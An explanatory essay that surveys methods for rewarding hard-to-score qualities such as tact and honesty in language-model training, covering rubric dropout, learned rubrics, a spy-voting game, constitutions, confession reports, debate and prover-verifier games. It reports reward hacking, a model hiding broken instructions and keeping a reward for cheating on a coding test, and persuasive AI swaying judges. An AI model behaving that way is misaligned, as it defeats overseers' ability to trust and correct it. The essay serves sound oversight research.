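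A stronger judge that took no part in training scored an 8-billion-parameter model every 20 steps. Without dropout, the model's score on difficult HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% and averaged 28.2% late in training. With half of the criteria dropped, it peaked at 31.5% and averaged 30.1%, so dropout mainly slowed the later decline. On research questions, dropout raised the late average from 50.4% to 57.4%.

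Dropout can't protect a quality that has no criterion. In the medical run, answers went from meeting 35.4% of the communication criteria to only 35.9%, and from 31.3% to 44.0% of the criteria about adapting to the user's context. The gain in adapting to context could matter for tact, but it was only about 2.5 points when the researchers dropped 30% of the criteria, so it may be partly luck.

People can also show how much each criterion should count by choosing between replies. If someone prefers a gentle reply that omits one symptom to a complete but cold one, gentleness must be worth more to them than that symptom. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) uses one to eight such choices per person to rule out sets of weights that would have picked the other reply. Sometimes no weights fit all of a person's choices, which means a weighted sum can't describe that person's judgement. Weights that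 do fit may still predict new choices badly, so the paper recommends checking them separately.

### Learning to grade from expert work

A model judge may not recognise good work even with a careful procedure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, September 2026) describes a test in which researchers at Meta removed one section from a published computer science paper and asked a model to write a replacement of similar length. Model judges preferred the replacement to the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. When the judge used a rubric written by GPT-5.6, it scored the model's version higher every time.

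The researchers assumed that the published section was better, which won't be true of every paper. *LitReview Arena* (2026) supports the assumption for a related kind of writing. Experts ranked literature reviews written by people first, while a model judge gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and gave GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. (Elo is a rating system from chess that turns wins and losses into a score.)

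Li and colleagues used the originals to correct the judge. They started with instructions for writing rubrics and measured how much higher the resulting rubrics scored the expert than the model. They then gave another language model the instructions, the score gap and the worst failures, and had it propose a revision. In a small trial with eight papers for training and five for validation, the rubrics initially favoured the model by an average of 4.2 points on the validation papers. After revision, they favoured the expert by 2.76.

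The early rubrics listed the claims and results that a section should contain, so they rewarded an introduction that retold the whole paper and penalised the expert for deliberate omissions. The later ones rewarded selection, economy and keeping to the section's purpose. The early rubrics again showed the bias towards presence criteria, but here the developers could detect it because they had examples of experts leaving things out.

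They then trained Qwen3.5-27B on the learned rubrics, looked for remaining differences between its writing and the experts', and repeated the process. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model to the original in 16 of 18 cases on sections of their own papers and 19 of 20 on continuations of stories. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), the Meta researcher Jason Weston announced the work with the words "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)". Those 38 judgements, all by team members, are the only human evidence, and none compared the trained model with an expert.

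The automatic scores are also less reassuring than they look. The trained model reached 9.6 on the least favourable of three learned rubrics, on a scale where the human originals score 10. But on one of those rubrics, most of the models tested, including the untrained Qwen model, scored above 10. A rubric that separates experts from one model at one stage of training may not do so for other models or stages. On Wikipedia articles, training raised the score only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The researchers suspect the judge used in training was too weak for that task.

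Even so, this approach adds new information, because expert writing contains choices that nobody had written down as criteria. It could protect concision, a sense of proportion and perhaps an author's voice. To protect tact, it would need real replies to frightened patients from people who are good at comforting them. Busy doctors may write accurate but curt messages, and a rubric learned from those would reward curtness. The method also assumes that every difference between the expert's text and the model's makes the expert's text better, but some differences may just be habits of human writing.

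Experts can also explain their choices. For *Creative Quality Alignment*, Zou and Xu (2026) recorded conversations in which an interviewer pressed a writing expert for unstated reasons, then trained a small model on about 100 of the resulting explanations. Their earlier attempt to break literary quality into a detailed tree of criteria had failed. After training, the model's probabilities became somewhat more sensitive to literary context, but the test used only 20 pairs and no human readers, so nobody knows whether its writing improved.

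For research papers, criteria written in advance may capture more of an expert's judgement than these failures suggest. *Into the Unknown* (2026) asked scientists to criticise AI-written papers that followed up on their own work. Rubrics written before the scientists had seen any of those papers covered 100%, 94% and 75% of the criticisms in three sets. A rubric covered a criticism if it had a criterion on the same point, but a judge could still apply that criterion wrongly.

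### Giving the task a hidden answer

Reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards (RLSVR) turns an open-ended task into a game whose answers a program can check. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which five copies of a model summarise the same report. Four copies see the whole report, and the fifth, the "spy", sees it with 20% hidden. Each copy then reads all five summaries and votes for the likely spy. The program can check every vote because it chose the spy.

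The program rewards voters for being right and writers for attracting little suspicion. Let $m_u$ be the number of votes for the spy, $m_j$ the number for another writer $j$, and $\bar m$ the average for the four writers who saw everything. With both of the formula's adjustable constants set to 1, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{spy}}=-(m_u-\bar m),\qquad r_j=\tfrac{1}{4}(m_u-\bar m)-(m_j-\bar m)$$

Suppose the spy gets three votes and one innocent writer gets two. Then $\bar m$ is 0.5, so the spy earns −2.5, the suspected writer −0.875 and each of the others +1.125. The suspected writer had the full report and loses points only because two players thought its summary looked thin. The voters' rewards can therefore be checked against the hidden answer, but the writers' rewards still depend on the voters' judgement. The paper's pseudocode describes the writers' rewards as "non-verifiable rewards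 made by detectors", although the main text calls the method's rewards verifiable.

This judgement is better grounded than an ordinary model judge's, because training keeps rewarding voters for detecting a real loss of information. In a test of creative writing, ten doctoral students ranked anonymous stories for 400 prompts. On the two test sets, they ranked stories from a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way above those from its original version 80% and 85% of the time. GPT-4o rated the trained model's stories about as good as those from a model trained with GPT-4o applying rubrics, a method that cost about $900 more in judging fees.

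The game most directly protects completeness and faithfulness to a source. One could try to extend it to tact by telling four players that the patient is a nurse who hates being coddled and hiding this from the fifth. Replies that suited the nurse would attract less suspicion, but so would a reply that began "As a nurse, you'll know" and ignored what the nurse wanted. The game rewards players for showing that they have the information, even if they don't use it well.

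*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) uses a simpler method of hiding the answer. The model sees two responses without being told which was preferred and has to pick the preferred one, so it practises recognising a good answer rather than writing one. A program can check the pick, but the judgment of which response is better comes from whoever made the original choice.

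### Principles and character

Developers can write values down once and train the model to apply them, instead of turning them into criteria for each prompt. Anthropic introduced a method for this, *Constitutional AI*, in 2022. The model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, then learns to imitate the revisions. Next, a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

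Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on explanation and less on rules. Anthropic uses it to generate training conversations and to rank possible answers. The company worries that training on a narrow rule can teach a broader and worse lesson. If a model must always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional subject, it may learn to protect itself instead of helping the person. This would be the same kind of substitution that the thyroid rubric produced, and it would affect behavior the criterion doesn't cover.

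A constitution contains new information about what its writers want, including how to weigh conflicting values. It offers much less guidance on whether a particular reply to a particular patient was tactful, and a model still makes that judgement. *Open Character Training* (Maiya and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the approach can at least produce a stable manner. In that study, three small open models were each trained to adopt eleven different characters. These characters withstood prompts designed to break them better than characters set by instructions alone, and the models' general abilities hardly changed. This is encouraging for warmth or candour, but a model with a stable character can still consistently misjudge what someone needs.

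### Paying separately for an honest report

OpenAI has tried to protect honesty without first working out how to score the answer. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 answer a request and then write a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions. A judge scored the report only for honesty, and this score didn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that had cheated on a coding test could therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn a second reward for admitting it.

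In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, not a share of its misbehaviour. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to admit 22% of its misbehaviour.

A confession may describe a shortcut that developers wouldn't have thought to look for. The method is therefore most promising for honesty about guesses, skipped steps and ignored instructions. It helps less if the model doesn't recognise its mistake. If it misclassifies a curt reply as considerate, an honest confession will repeat the error. Confessing may not improve the answer, so someone has to read the confession and act on it. If developers penalise answers because of what the model confessed, they restore the incentive to hide it.

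### Helping a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two models argue for different answers while a weaker judge decides which is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. A judge who couldn't find an error in a long argument may be able to assess it once the opposing model points to the line that contains it.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate in 2024 in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't see, and a program confirmed which of their quotations were genuine. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. The same year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate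 again helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When the judge could see everything, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

Debate seems to work best for getting evidence to a judge. It could help the judge assess whether a paper's conclusion follows from its data, or whether medical advice rests on a study that doesn't exist. If the question is whether a condolence letter is patronising, the judge already has the letter, and neither debater can quote anything that settles the matter. A debater might still point out a phrase the judge had skimmed over.

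Prover-verifier games train a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a strong model to write both correct solutions and convincing wrong ones to school mathematics problems, while a small verifier learned to tell them apart. People under time pressure also became better at judging the solutions. The strong model gained less accuracy than it would have from training on right answers alone. The method directly protects legibility, which right-or-wrong rewards don't measure, but training the verifier required an answer key.

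Developers could keep people as the final judges, but people may approve of an answer because it is persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuading someone to donate is different from persuading them that a bad answer is good. Still, training on human approval rewards a model for using whatever persuasive ability it has, and in the shopping experiment people initially rated the misleading chatbot about as highly as the better one. Human judgement is safer when the judges have evidence not selected by the model, or when they judge after learning the outcome.

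### Leaving a quality out of the reward

By analogy with Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for paying the builder a fixed wage, developers might do better not to reward tact at all. They could rely on the manners the model learned from imitation and train less hard on everything else. This would at least keep direct pressure off tact, whereas rewarding a poor measure of it would give the policy something to exploit.

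The medical results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* partly support this view. None of the reinforcement learning methods in the table matched the original model's 54.1 for appropriateness, but a model trained only to imitate good answers to the same kind of prompts reached 66.3. However, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate science answers lost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond.

Weaker pressure during reinforcement learning was less successful. A large enough penalty for drifting from the original model kept the model appropriate, but only because it had nearly stopped learning. Stopping early would also have been difficult, because in separate runs with the ordinary weighted sum, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

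Whether a quality left out of the reward survives depends partly on what else developers train the model on. Wang and colleagues trained one model on mathematics with their spy game, then tested its creative writing, which this training had never rewarded. GPT-4o preferred its stories to the original model's only 40.9% of the time. After training on summaries instead, the figure was 59.1%.

Stopping early worked better in the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, where ordinary training improved answers for about 240 steps before the stronger judge's scores began to fall. But the developers needed that judge to find the peak, and it cost 20 times as much as the one used in training. Weaker pressure thus still requires someone to assess quality, though far less often. A few hundred careful human comparisons at each checkpoint might be enough to notice a large decline in tact. The model also never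 adapts directly to those comparisons if developers use them only to decide when to stop.
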